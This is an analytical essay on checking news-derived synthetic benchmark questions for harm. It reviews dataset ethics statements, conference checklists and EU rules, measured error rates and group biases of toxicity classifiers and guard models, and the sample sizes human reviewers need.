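The rule against local subjects is meant to keep questions relevant, not to protect privacy, though it would probably have removed Daily Oracle's question about a body in a bin. It wouldn't protect a private person in a national story, such as a witness in a famous trial. The reviewers already had each question and its article, so a fifth rule about harm would have added little work. The paper has no ethics statement.

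### Forecasts about arrests and trials

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, wrote questions about events that had not yet happened. They started from 2,000 news articles and 500 revenue forecasts for large American companies. A model with web search proposed up to seven rough questions from each one, and another pass turned these into 14,073 precise questions.

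Four verifiers, also models with web access, then checked each question. One judged whether it rewarded research and good judgement, another whether its wording was unambiguous, and a third whether an AI agent could find the answer later. The fourth made a quick forecast to identify questions that were too easy, but Bosse and colleagues found so few that they kept them. A question had to get the top rating from each of the other three verifiers. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, or about 11%.

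Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of their questions are verifiable and unambiguous. The figure comes from an expert who worked out the answers to 100 randomly chosen questions and found that three had to be annulled. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be between about 92% and 99%. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its human-written questions.

In a separate review of 149 questions, expert forecasters accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The 96% is therefore the share of questions that can be settled, which is higher than the share an expert would want to use.

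None of the verifiers' instructions in Bosse and colleagues' paper mentions harm, privacy or offensive content, and the paper has no ethics statement either. They did check for variety by having GPT-5.2 compare 180 pairs of questions on the same topic, and it found no duplicates. This is good evidence that the questions don't repeat one another, but it doesn't show that they cover different countries or groups fairly.

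Selecting for good forecasting questions may even favour sensitive ones. Under the instructions, outcomes should have a probability between 5% and 95%, and ideally between 30% and 70%. In a criminal case, this means preferring questions where nobody yet knows whether prosecutors will bring charges or a court will convict. Of the 1,499 questions, 150 are about court cases and investigations. One is whether a top leader of either of two Moldovan political groups will be arrested or charged over illegal campaign financing.

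That question connects a small number of identifiable politicians with a crime they may not have committed, although it is neutrally worded and its subject is of obvious public interest. The answer to about 71% of the questions in the set was "no". If the same were true of questions about arrests and charges, most would be about events that never happened, and the speculation would remain in the test after news coverage had stopped. A simple rule could allow such questions about senior officials and forbid them about private people.

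### DRAGOn's eight criteria

*DRAGOn* tests systems that look up news articles before answering. Its pipeline first reduces Russian news to simple facts, each linking two names or things by a relation, such as an actor who "voiced" a cartoon character. It then drops facts that Wikidata already contains, so that only new ones remain. A false claim in the news would pass this filter, since Wikidata wouldn't contain it.

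A language model turns the facts into questions, and several programs then filter the questions. One checks the grammar, and another discards any question without a named entity, such as a person, place or organisation. The pipeline also drops questions that small models can answer from memory. Finally, a judge model, POLLUX 7B, rates each question and answer on eight criteria from 0 to 2, and a rating of 1 is enough to pass.

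The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with people's on 532 examples. Precision and recall here measure how well the judge picks out questions that people judged good, not how well it catches harmful ones. In a separate study, three experts rated finished questions from three monthly versions, and the last column gives the range of their approval.

| Criterion | Judge's precision | Judge's recall | Finished questions that people approved |
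|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar of the question | 0.96 | 0.99 | 96–99% |
| Clarity | 0.99 | 0.62 | 99–100% |
| Naturalness | 0.96 | 0.52 | 96–98% |
| Article contains the answer | 0.94 | 0.71 | 98–99% |
| Article is needed for the answer | 0.93 | 0.95 | 95–98% |
| Correct answer | 0.95 | 0.82 | 92–96% |
| Only one possible answer | 0.85 | 0.78 | 76–80% |
| Grammar of the answer | 0.91 | 0.97 | 71–79% |

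The judge discards many good questions, including almost half of those that people found natural. The researchers accept this because they have far more questions than they need, and the finished set uses only 150 of each of four types. Even after filtering, people thought at least a fifth of the questions had another possible answer.

High precision also doesn't show how many bad questions a judge catches. If 500 of the 532 examples were clear, a judge that passed 310 of them and three of the 32 unclear ones would match the table's figures for clarity and catch 29 bad questions. If 527 were clear, a judge that passed 327 of them and three of the five unclear ones would match the same figures but catch only two. *DRAGOn* doesn't report how many of the 532 examples were bad. A similar test of a harm filter should report the share of harmful items caught, since harmful items may also be rare.

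*DRAGOn*, unlike the two forecasting papers, has an ethics statement. It says the benchmark includes metrics that identify and measure bias in models' output, and promises future datasets designed to test for bias. The paper's appendices don't support the first claim. One defines the eight criteria in the table, none of which concerns bias. Another lists the measures used to score the tested systems. These cover padding, factual accuracy, completeness and faithfulness to the source, so a system could do well on all of them while repeating a slanted article.

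A measure of slant would have been useful, because three of the 11 sources (TASS, RIA Novosti and Rossiyskaya Gazeta) belong to the Russian state. The statement also encourages anonymising personal information, but the pipeline requires named entities, many of which are people. Outsiders can see the questions but not the official answers, so they can't fully check the result. Keeping the answers private prevents cheating, but it also hides any false accusations in them. The researchers plan to release older versions, which would let others look for such errors.

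### Warnings, promises and advice to users

Ethics statements in papers on synthetic data often contain a general warning that language models can be biased, a promise to study the problem later, or advice that users should filter the data themselves. An example from outside news, *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2026), has all three. The paper presents CommonSyn, a set of 83,184 sentences about everyday situations, used to train models to combine given words, such as "bicycle", "ride" and "street", into a sensible sentence.

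To filter CommonSyn for quality, a program checked that each sentence contained the required words, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored its grammar and plausibility from 1 to 10. Sentences that scored below 4 were dropped, and those that differed most from the rest were favoured. This measure of variety compares the sentences' overall meaning, so it wouldn't show whether the women in them usually cook and the men usually drive.

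The ethics statement warns that language models can encode gender and racial biases. It leaves a systematic evaluation of the sentences to future work and recommends that users check for bias and filter where needed. The statement cites earlier research on such biases that Bollegala co-wrote, so lack of expertise probably wasn't the reason the evaluation was left out.

This is more honest than claiming a check that never happened, but it doesn't tell users which sentences are suspect or how many there are.

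Advising users to filter is even less suitable for test data. If ten companies each remove different questions from a news quiz, they take slightly different tests, so nobody can compare their scores exactly. It would be better for the maker to filter once before release. If someone finds harmful items later, the maker could publish a list of them with a new version number, so that everyone removes the same ones.

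Some papers on synthetic data discuss limitations without mentioning harm. *Make LLM Learn to Synthesize from Streaming Experiences through Feedback* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator with rewards for correct format, fluency, relevance and variety. Its limitations section covers how the model uses past experience and how varied the tasks were. Leaving harm out of the rewards could matter more than leaving it out of an ordinary filter, because the generator learns from the rewards. A fluent, relevant stereotype would earn a good reward, so training would not discourage it.

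A basic check can be small. For UPDESH, annotators looked at only 500 samples, and the published result gives users a number instead of a general warning.

### What conferences and documentation standards ask

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, asks authors to complete a checklist on responsible research. One question is whether they discuss how they checked their data for offensive content and for information that names or uniquely identifies people, and any steps they took to protect or anonymise the data. Other questions cover which demographic groups the data represent and what instructions and warnings annotators received.

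The checklist mainly requires disclosure. Authors can answer "no" and explain why, so a completed checklist doesn't show that anyone screened the data. Most items in news datasets name someone, so a useful answer to the question about names would say how many items name private people and why the test needs them.

The 2025 checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, is less direct. It covers compliance with a code of ethics, possible negative effects on society, documentation of new datasets, and safeguards for data with a high risk of misuse. The 2021 version specifically covered personal information and offensive content. In 2025 the conference also required authors who submitted new datasets to its datasets track to describe them in Croissant, a machine-readable format with optional fields for known biases and sensitive personal information. Conferences revise these rules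 regularly, so authors need to check the version for the year they submit.

*Datasheets for Datasets*, a documentation template that Timnit Gebru and colleagues first proposed in 2018, has the most detailed questions. Dataset creators use it to state whether anything in the data might offend, threaten or upset someone who views it directly, and whether anyone could identify individuals, even indirectly. The second question would cover Daily Oracle's item about the body in the bin, which contains an address but no name. Creators also state who maintains the dataset and how errors are corrected. For news questions, they could explain what happens when an outlet retracts a story or a court clears a suspect.

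In January 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, published AI 800-2, voluntary draft guidance on choosing automated benchmarks for language models, running them and reporting the results. It mainly concerns whether a score supports the conclusions people draw from it. That question is relevant to unequal coverage but less so to slurs or private names, because a test can contain them and still measure its subject well.

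### When the EU AI Act covers test data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The rules cover test data as well as training data. The Act defines test data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's expected performance before it goes on the market or into service.

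Suppose a company builds a hiring tool on a language model and, before selling the tool, uses a news quiz to confirm that it understands text. The quiz would probably count as test data, so the company would have to examine it for biases that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. The company would also have to make sure the quiz was relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

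Article 10 places duties on the provider of a high-risk system, not on whoever wrote the questions, so a university that publishes the same quiz for comparing chatbots has no duty under it. OpenForesight, DRAGOn and Bosse and colleagues' set are therefore outside Article 10 unless a provider uses them for a high-risk system. The article also does not specifically prohibit offensive wording. A test could contain a graphic description of a killing and still meet its requirements on bias and accuracy.

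These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

The EU's data protection law already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. A question that names a living person contains personal data, and the law gives extra protection to information about criminal convictions and offences. Exemptions for research and journalism differ between countries, so a developer who plans to publish questions about named suspects should get legal advice first.

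## How well do automatic content filters work on news?

Nobody seems to have measured how well a harm filter works on test questions written from news. Studies of web text, reader comments and news articles suggest that a good filter would catch most openly abusive items, but that most of the items it flagged would be harmless. A filter that checks one item at a time also can't detect skewed coverage, because that requires checking the whole set.

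### How each kind of filter decides

The simplest filter flags any text that contains a word on a list, whatever the context. It is fast, and anyone can see why it flagged a text. But a listed word can also have harmless uses. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) found that "bitch" in one collection of historical newspapers always referred to a dog or another animal. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a filter that blocks an article on cancer research because it contains the word "breast".

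A toxicity classifier learns from texts that people have labelled and gives each new text a score between 0 and 1. The developer chooses a threshold and removes every text that scores above it. The best-known classifier is Google's Perspective, which detects language rude or unreasonable enough that it could make someone leave a discussion. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that its score is the estimated probability that a text is toxic, not its severity. A text that scores 0.7 may therefore be milder than one that scores 0.5.

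Small changes to a filter's threshold can greatly change how much text it keeps. When Welbl and colleagues used Perspective to filter C4, a large collection of web pages, a threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of the documents, 0.1 kept 57% and 0.05 kept 22%. Classifiers also do worse on text unlike their training data, which for Perspective was online comments. The classifier that Arnett and colleagues tried on old books and newspapers gave higher scores to text with many capital letters and gave too much weight to words like "fear" and "army", both of which are common in news. Perspective closes at the end of 2026, so new pipelines need another filter.

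A guard model also names the category of harm, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for cases that depend on context. Guard models can consider a whole sentence, but they cover only the harms on their lists. AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Content Moderation*, tested Llama Guard 3 on tweets that people had labelled offensive but not hateful. The model classified 69% of them as normal, possibly because its list includes hate but not general harassment.

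Developers also built guard models mainly to check chatbot conversations, where the usual worry is that someone wants help with a crime. A news question about how a bomber obtained explosives uses words similar to those in such a request, but has a different purpose.

The most flexible filter is a general language model with a written policy, which can include rules specific to news quizzes, such as a ban on distractors that accuse a real person of a crime. Arnett and colleagues wrote a policy that distinguishes reporting harm from doing harm. It scores texts from 0 to 3, giving 0 to a text that mentions stereotypes or violence objectively and 3 to one that promotes hatred or calls for violence. Even so, the models they tried, all from 2024 or earlier, were very sensitive to any description of a violent event.

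A policy check is cheap enough to run on every item. Running OKBench's validator on the whole set cost less than $2, and a harm check of similar length with the same model would cost about as much.

### What advertisers' filters do with news

Some of the evidence on how filters treat real news articles comes from advertising. Companies pay "brand safety" services to keep their ads away from articles they don't want to appear beside. Smith and colleagues compared three of these services: DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and Oracle. They collected the services' ratings from the advertising code on some publishers' web pages, so they didn't need access to the services themselves.

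The study covered 4,352 articles on 51 news sites and found ratings for 3,219 of them. At least one service rated 1,416 of these (43.99%) unsafe. The share was 52.14% on general and breaking news sites and 32.67% on sites about a single subject, such as business or cars.

Only 89 articles, all from Forbes, had ratings from all three services, which disagreed on 37 of them (41.57%). Another 583 articles had ratings from exactly two services, which disagreed on 22.98%. The first rate is higher partly because three services have more chances to disagree than two. It is also a rough estimate, since it comes from only 89 articles on a single site.

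The figures 43.99% and 41.57% are not error rates, because no panel of people labelled the articles and the study has no correct answers to compare the ratings with. "Unsafe" here means that an advertiser might not want to appear next to the article, not that the article harms anyone. An airline, for example, has good reason to keep its ads away from a careful report on a plane crash. Integral Ad Science's categories include natural disasters, infectious diseases, protests and negative political news, and DoubleVerify's include celebrity gossip. Integral Ad Science uses 29 categories, DoubleVerify 17 and Oracle 10, so two services could disagree about an article and both be right by their own standards.

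Different standards explain only part of the disagreement between services. Even when Smith and colleagues compared ratings within the same category, the services often disagreed. For hate speech, Oracle and Integral Ad Science disagreed on 27 of the 31 articles that at least one of them had flagged. Some ratings were also plainly wrong. Integral Ad Science gave an article about an update to Samsung phones its highest risk level for drugs. Oracle classified a New Yorker article about Black identity as crime. DoubleVerify did not flag a report on exploding pagers for death or injury, although it mentioned nine deaths and 2,750 injuries.

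The study is good evidence that the choice of filter affects which news articles are kept. Two developers who started from the same articles but used different services would build noticeably different tests. The study also suggests that advertising filters are poorly suited to making tests, because these filters would remove much of the general news for reasons unrelated to harm.

### How many harmless items a filter removes

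Suppose a developer generates 2,000 items, of which 20 are harmful, and uses a filter with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate. These rates are assumptions, not measurements on news. The filter would catch 16 harmful items and miss four. It would also flag 198 of the 1,980 harmless items. Only 16 of its 214 flags would be correct, a precision of about 7.5%.

The filter would still be useful. If the developer removed everything it flagged, 1,786 items would remain, four of them harmful. The harmful share would fall from 1% to 0.22%, but the developer would also lose a tenth of the harmless items.

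The assumed rates are close to what one small recent model achieved on other kinds of text. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested models on about 1,400 items from seven existing safety tests, including requests to chatbots, chatbot replies, conversations and statements about social groups. Roughly half the items were harmful, and each model had to decide whether to flag each one. The first two columns below are from the study, and the last two apply those rates to the 2,000 invented items.

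| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Harmful items caught, of 20 | Harmless items removed, of 1,980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 15 | 113 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 16 | 192 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 18 | 368 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 9 | 194 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 18 | 1,679 |

Filters with similar overall accuracy can make different errors. Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-5.4-mini were each right about 86% of the time, but Qwen flagged almost twice as many harmless items and missed less than half as many harmful ones. Switching from gpt-5.4-mini to Qwen would catch about two more harmful items and remove about 176 more harmless ones. The switch makes sense only if leaving in one harmful item is worse than losing about 80 harmless ones. That could be true for a news quiz, since questions from another day's news can replace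 the lost ones.

Hu also tested four guard models. All of them flagged fewer harmless items than the average general model did, although Llama-3.1-8B raises that average because it flagged almost everything. Their miss rates varied more. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and Google's ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2%.

None of the items came from news. The models are also small or old by late-2026 standards, so the best current models may do considerably better. Small changes to the instructions affected some models' errors. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the main type of error reversed in four of 12 tests. A developer should therefore measure a filter's errors with the exact instructions the pipeline will use.

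Filters can be much more accurate when the harm is easy to define. AlDahoul and colleagues asked models to pick out sexual content in 850 short article descriptions. GPT-4o flagged 0.4% of the harmless descriptions and missed 6.5% of the sexual ones. At those rates, it would remove about eight of the 1,980 harmless items and catch 19 of the 20 harmful ones. Most harms in a news quiz are harder to recognise because they depend on who is named and whether the claim is true.

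Using two filters can help. Suppose each has 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and their mistakes are unrelated. Removing only the items that both filters flag eliminates about 13 harmful items and 20 harmless ones, and raises precision to about 39%. Removing every item that either filter flags eliminates 19 harmful items and 376 harmless ones. The benefit would be smaller with real filters because they tend to make some of the same mistakes.

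### Which harmless items get flagged

Losing a tenth of the harmless items at random would hardly affect a test. But filters don't make mistakes at random.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) studied seven systems on English sentences from Common Crawl. Four were filters that developers use to clean training data: a list of slurs, a list of sexual words and two classifiers. The other three were the guard models Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge.

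Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided which ones they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. One sentence they would have kept praises two characters in a story, one of them an African-American drag queen.

Those percentages probably overstate how often the systems are wrong on ordinary text, because Stranisci and colleagues chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are likely to be the hardest. The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was only moderate, at 0.46, and other people might have removed more sentences.

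The students were also judging training data, where a developer may want a wide range of opinions. All three guard models flagged a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in large numbers of foreigners. One student noted that removing it would lose a political point of view. In a news quiz, the same accusation could be acceptable if attributed to whoever made it, but not if presented as fact.

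The study also compares how often each system flagged sentences that mention different groups:

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |

These rates are so high because the comparison includes only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they don't apply to ordinary web text or to news. They also don't account for what the sentences are about. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mention Central Americans, for instance, but 99.3% of those sentences contained a word from the sexual list. Many may have come from pornography or escort advertisements, and Llama Guard could have flagged those for their sexual content rather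 than for the group they mention. Sexual content could also explain part of the gap for transgender people and for women. A fairer comparison would use pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

There is better evidence that mentioning a group can itself cause errors. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small classifier on comments from news sites and checked it against people's labels. It was wrong on 5.35% of test comments. Its error rate was about 20 percentage points higher for comments that mention white people than for comments that mention no group. The gap was about 17 points for comments that mention Black people or gay and lesbian people, but only about four points for those that mention Christians.

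Hateful comments often mention the writer's own race as well as the target's, so a classifier can learn to associate any mention of race with hate. This may explain the result for white people. Surana's figures are approximate, since only 276 of the test comments mention white people and 129 mention gay or lesbian people.

Surana gave each group its own threshold, which narrowed the gap for white people by only 0.2 points and widened it for Muslims by 1.9. The classifier was often highly confident when it was wrong, so no threshold could separate its mistakes from real abuse. For the same reason, sending only the least certain cases to a person would miss many of the mistakes.

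Filters can also react to words that have nothing to do with a group. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) gave language models 1.25 million reader comments posted under news articles. Among comments that human raters considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it, or a similar word, at least four times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku flagged a comment as toxic when it recommended that "you" read an awesome article, but not when "they" replaced "you". All seven language models in the study had this bias to some degree.

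Few news questions address the reader as "you", so this error should be uncommon in a news quiz, except in quotations. But it shows that a filter can learn a rule nobody intended. Yue and Vance also prove that a filter can agree well with human labels overall and still have such a bias, because its few errors can all fall on the same kind of text. A test maker who checks only a filter's accuracy could miss the bias.

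Researchers have known since at least 2021 that filters can remove text by and about minorities. Welbl and colleagues trained language models on web text filtered with Perspective. Filtering made all the models worse at predicting text, but the damage was greater for text about women than about men, for text about Hispanic Americans than about European Americans, and for tweets in African-American English than in white-aligned English. Albert Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*.

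Perspective's mistakes help explain this. Welbl and colleagues found that 30.2% of the passages from their most strictly filtered model that Perspective still rated as probably toxic contained the word "gay". People judged most of the passages with high toxicity scores from heavily filtered models to be harmless.

The likely damage to a test set depends on how many items the filter removes. Suppose 40 of the 1,980 harmless items mention transgender people. If a filter flags 10% of harmless items in general but 18% of these, a ratio close to Llama Guard's, about 33 of the 40 would remain, compared with 36 if it flagged them at the 10% rate. The extra loss is only three items, but the group may already be underrepresented because the generator refused some articles about it or because news outlets rarely covered it. A filter with a higher false positive rate would also do far more damage.

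### Filtering the article or the finished item

A developer can filter either the source articles or the finished test questions. No published study seems to compare the two approaches, but there are good reasons to check the questions.

An article filter can't catch anything that the generator adds, such as a false accusation in a distractor or a loaded verb in the question. It also discards useful material. If a report on a council meeting quotes one insult, the filter removes the details of the vote, the budget and the date too. A developer who dropped every article that at least one of the advertising services flagged would lose about half of the general news in Smith and colleagues' sample. The remaining articles would contain less about crime, war and disasters, so the test would provide little evidence of how models handle those subjects.

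Filtering items has the opposite weakness, because a single question provides little context. A filter often can't determine whether a named person is an official or a private citizen, or whether anyone really made the accusation in one of the options. Giving the filter the article and the answer key along with the item solves this. A general language model could then check, for example, whether a distractor names a witness as a suspect.

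A narrow article filter can still help with stories where almost any question would do harm, such as a report that identifies the victim of a sexual assault. It would also spare human reviewers from reading the most graphic reports.

### Removing, replacing or rewriting

Once a filter has flagged an item, the developer can delete it, replace it or rewrite it. Arnett and colleagues chose rewriting for some of their data because they were working with old books and newspapers, which are in limited supply. They scored each text from 0 to 3 for five problems: racial, sexual, religious and disability bias, and violence. The plan is as follows:

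- Texts with a total of 7 or more go to a language model for rewriting.
- Texts with a total of 4 to 6, or a single score of 3 and no others, get a warning that explains the problem.
- The rest stay as they are.

The language model must remove the offensive content but keep the style and wording as close to the original as possible. Arnett and colleagues don't report a test of how well this works, but they mention that when a text contained only hateful claims, the model rewrote it to oppose them. Such a change may be acceptable in training data, but it would ruin a test question. If a councillor called asylum seekers "parasites" and a model softens the answer to "a burden on services", the answer key contains something the councillor never said.

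A rewriting system also has to find the words that caused the problem, which guard models do badly. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on chatbot conversations. The best at finding the passages that justified its decisions, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored only 12–15% on that task, although it scored 84–88% for deciding whether a text was safe.

Deleting the item is safer, and news is plentiful enough to allow it. But if most flagged items are about the same few subjects, deleting them leaves the test with fewer questions on those subjects. It may be better to have the generator write a new question from the same article and to delete the item only if two or three attempts fail. For an article about a massacre, the generator might then ask about the court that will try the suspects instead of the victims' injuries.

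Rewriting is less risky for distractors, since the generator invented them. Any new or rewritten item should go through the answer check and the harm filter again, because it can introduce a new mistake.

Adding a warning to the item would change the question the models answer. Developers could instead put warnings in the documentation, where they would help people who read the test.

### Checks across the whole set

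A toxicity classifier detects rude or abusive language, so it can miss prejudice that is calmly worded. One of Hu's examples is the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which contains no slur. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but OLMo-2-7B did not. Language models can therefore catch some politely worded prejudice when it is stated openly.

Some biases, such as skewed coverage or a set of distractors whose surnames all come from one minority, don't appear in any single sentence. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that measures of toxicity don't cover biases that appear only across many samples.

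A developer can find these patterns by counting how often each country, political party and gender appears, and in what role, such as expert, official, victim or suspect. It is best to count in the source articles, in the items before filtering and in the finished set. Suppose women make up 26% of the people in the articles, 21% in the unfiltered items and 20% in the finished set. The generator would have caused most of the drop, so changing the filter would hardly help. If the share instead stayed at 26% until filtering and then fell to 20%, the filter would be the cause.

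The developer should also publish how many items on each subject the filter removed. Otherwise, if a test has few questions about refugees, users can't tell whether the outlets ignored refugees or the filter deleted the questions.

Counts can't show whether a filter treats two groups differently when everything else is equal. To test that, the developer can take 200 harmless items, copy each one with only a person's name or nationality changed, and run the filter on both versions. Suppose the filter's decision differs for 12 pairs, and in ten of them it flags only the version with a Muslim name. If the names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, so this would be reasonable evidence of bias. Yue and Vance used the same method when they replaced "you" with words like "they" and left the rest of each comment unchanged.

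To test the generator instead, a developer can swap the name in the source article. If the generator writes a question about the defendant's criminal record when the name is Ahmed and about the trial date when the name is Andrew, the difference may reflect bias. But the questions may also vary from run to run, so the developer would need to run each version several times to separate bias from chance.

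Name swapping works best for people absent from the model's training data. Replacing the prime minister's name with an invented one makes the question factually wrong, and the model's response may change because of that error rather than the name. The altered copies should also use invented names and stay private, because swapping in a real person's name could falsely link that person to someone else's crime.

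Place names are easy to count, but counting people by gender or religion often requires outside information. Kraft and colleagues looked people up in Wikidata, which works for politicians and athletes but not for most private citizens. Guessing from first names would fill some of the gaps, but with more errors for names that are rare in the program's data.

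## What can human reviewers catch?

Human reviewers can recognise harms that a filter misses, such as a distractor that names a real witness as a suspect. But they read slowly, and a daily test set can contain thousands of items. Developers therefore have to decide which items people will read and how much they can conclude from the results.

### Choosing what to read

Reviewers can read a random sample, every item that a filter flags, every item about a listed sensitive subject, or the whole set. In the earlier example, a filter flags 214 of 2,000 items and catches 16 of the 20 harmful ones. Suppose the 2,000 items are one day's set, and 300 of them, including 12 of the harmful ones, concern listed subjects such as crime suspects, children and religious groups.

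The participants whom Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) studied in *The Explanation Makes Sense* took 81 to 97 seconds on average to reconsider a short news extract. At 90 seconds per item, the workload would be as follows:

| What people read | Items | Hours per day | Harmful items found, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 200 | 5 | 2 on average |
| Every flagged item | 214 | 5.4 | 16 |
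| Every item on listed subjects | 300 | 7.5 | 12 |
| Whole set | 2,000 | 50 | 20 |

These figures optimistically assume that reviewers recognise every harmful item they read. Reading the whole set would take six people working full time and, at $20 an hour, cost $1,000 a day. OKBench's models wrote and checked a slightly larger set for $4.21.

Reviewers find the most harm per hour by reading flagged items. They find less with the subject list in this example, but it can help them catch calmly worded items that the filter passes. *Who and What?* (2026) found that mentions of nationalities, religions and political groups were associated with variation in how people labeled harmful language. It warns that a moderation system shouldn't react to every text about Muslims or Jews, and suggests sending certain topics to human reviewers.

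Experts can also review the pipeline's instructions. An expert who read OKBench's instruction to use "partial truths" as distractors might notice that it can lead to false claims about real people. Fixing it would improve every later set, so a few hours of expert time could prevent more harm than weeks of reading items. The developer would need to repeat the review only when the instructions or the generator changed. However, experts who read only the instructions wouldn't notice when the generator fails to follow them.

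According to *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (2024), people review the AI-generated items on the Duolingo English Test, a language exam, for quality and, under written guidelines, for fairness and bias. Their feedback informs the prompts and the design of later items. The reviewers also have to watch for hallucinations, which are unlikely in items that people write.

### What a random sample can prove

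If a share p of the items are harmful and someone reads n items chosen at random, the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one harmful item is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.5% and n at 200, this is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. If ten of 2,000 items were harmful, a reviewer who read 200 items chosen at random would find no harmful ones more than a third of the time.

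| Items read | Chance of seeing harm if 0.1% is harmful | If 0.5% is harmful | If 2% is harmful | Upper limit if reviewers find none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 22% | 64% | 6% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 98% | 1.5% |
| 600 | 45% | 95% | Over 99.9% | 0.5% |

The last column gives the highest rate of harmful items that is still plausible, at the 95% confidence level, when reviewers find none in the sample. For 200 items, this is the rate p at which a sample would contain no harmful items only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^200 = 0.05 gives a p of about 1.5%. The rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of items read.

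If reviewers find no harmful items in a sample of 200, the full set of 2,000 could therefore still contain up to 30. The exact limit is about 28, because the reviewers have already read a tenth of the set. OKBench's clarity check covered 200 questions, so a harm check of the same size would leave this much uncertainty.

The limit is higher if reviewers miss some harmful items. If they recognise only 70% of those they read, finding none in a sample of 200 is consistent with a harmful rate of up to about 2.1%, or 43 items.

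Developers of daily sets can combine samples from different days. If people read 200 items every day for 30 days and find no harm, the upper limit on the average rate is 3/6,000, or one item per daily set. But a single day's set could be much worse than the average, such as the one made the day after a massacre.

### Why reviewers need unflagged items too

Reviewers who read only the flagged items learn nothing about the harmful items that the filter missed. In the example, 16 of the 214 flags are correct whether the filter missed four harmful items or 40.

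To estimate how many harmful items the filter missed, someone has to read a random sample of the 1,786 unflagged items. If four of these are harmful, a sample of 200 has only a 38% chance of including any of them. Even if the sample is clean, about 27 of the unflagged items could still be harmful. The developer then couldn't rule out a recall as low as 37% (16 of 43), although the filter's true recall is 80%.

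Ten days of samples would give a better estimate. Suppose reviewers find 160 harmful items among the flagged ones and four in a sample of 2,000 from the 17,860 unflagged ones. That suggests about 36 missed items in total and a recall of about 82%.

Reading only a random sample of the whole set would also be a mistake, because it would leave most of the harmful items in place, including those the filter had already found.

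### Who decides what is harmful

These calculations treat each item as either harmful or harmless, but reviewers often disagree. If one reviewer marks one item in a sample of 200 as harmful and another marks four, their estimates for a set of 2,000 are 10 and 40 harmful items.

Reviewers' judgments can depend on whether they belong to the group that a text targets. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), people outside the targeted group rated content about Asian people as less toxic than members did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. A panel of outsiders could therefore overlook insults to one group while removing harmless questions about another.

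Reviewers' expertise can also affect what they flag. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites research in which amateur annotators labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even though both groups had received training.

Studies disagree on whether reviewers' backgrounds affect how they label text. *Who and What?* found that no characteristic of the annotators reliably explained differences in their labels, though several features of the text did. One possible reason for the conflict with *ModelCitizens* is that general traits such as age or education matter less than belonging to the group under attack.

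A majority vote can hide these differences. If one of five reviewers belongs to the group that an item mentions, the other four can outvote that person. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied classifiers trained on majority labels for hateful and offensive posts. Three attempts to correct the classifiers after training failed to restore accuracy on disputed posts. The paper concludes that the annotators need to be more representative.

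News quiz questions are easy to replace, so a better rule would be to keep every reviewer's verdict and recheck a question if even one reviewer gives a specific reason for calling it harmful.

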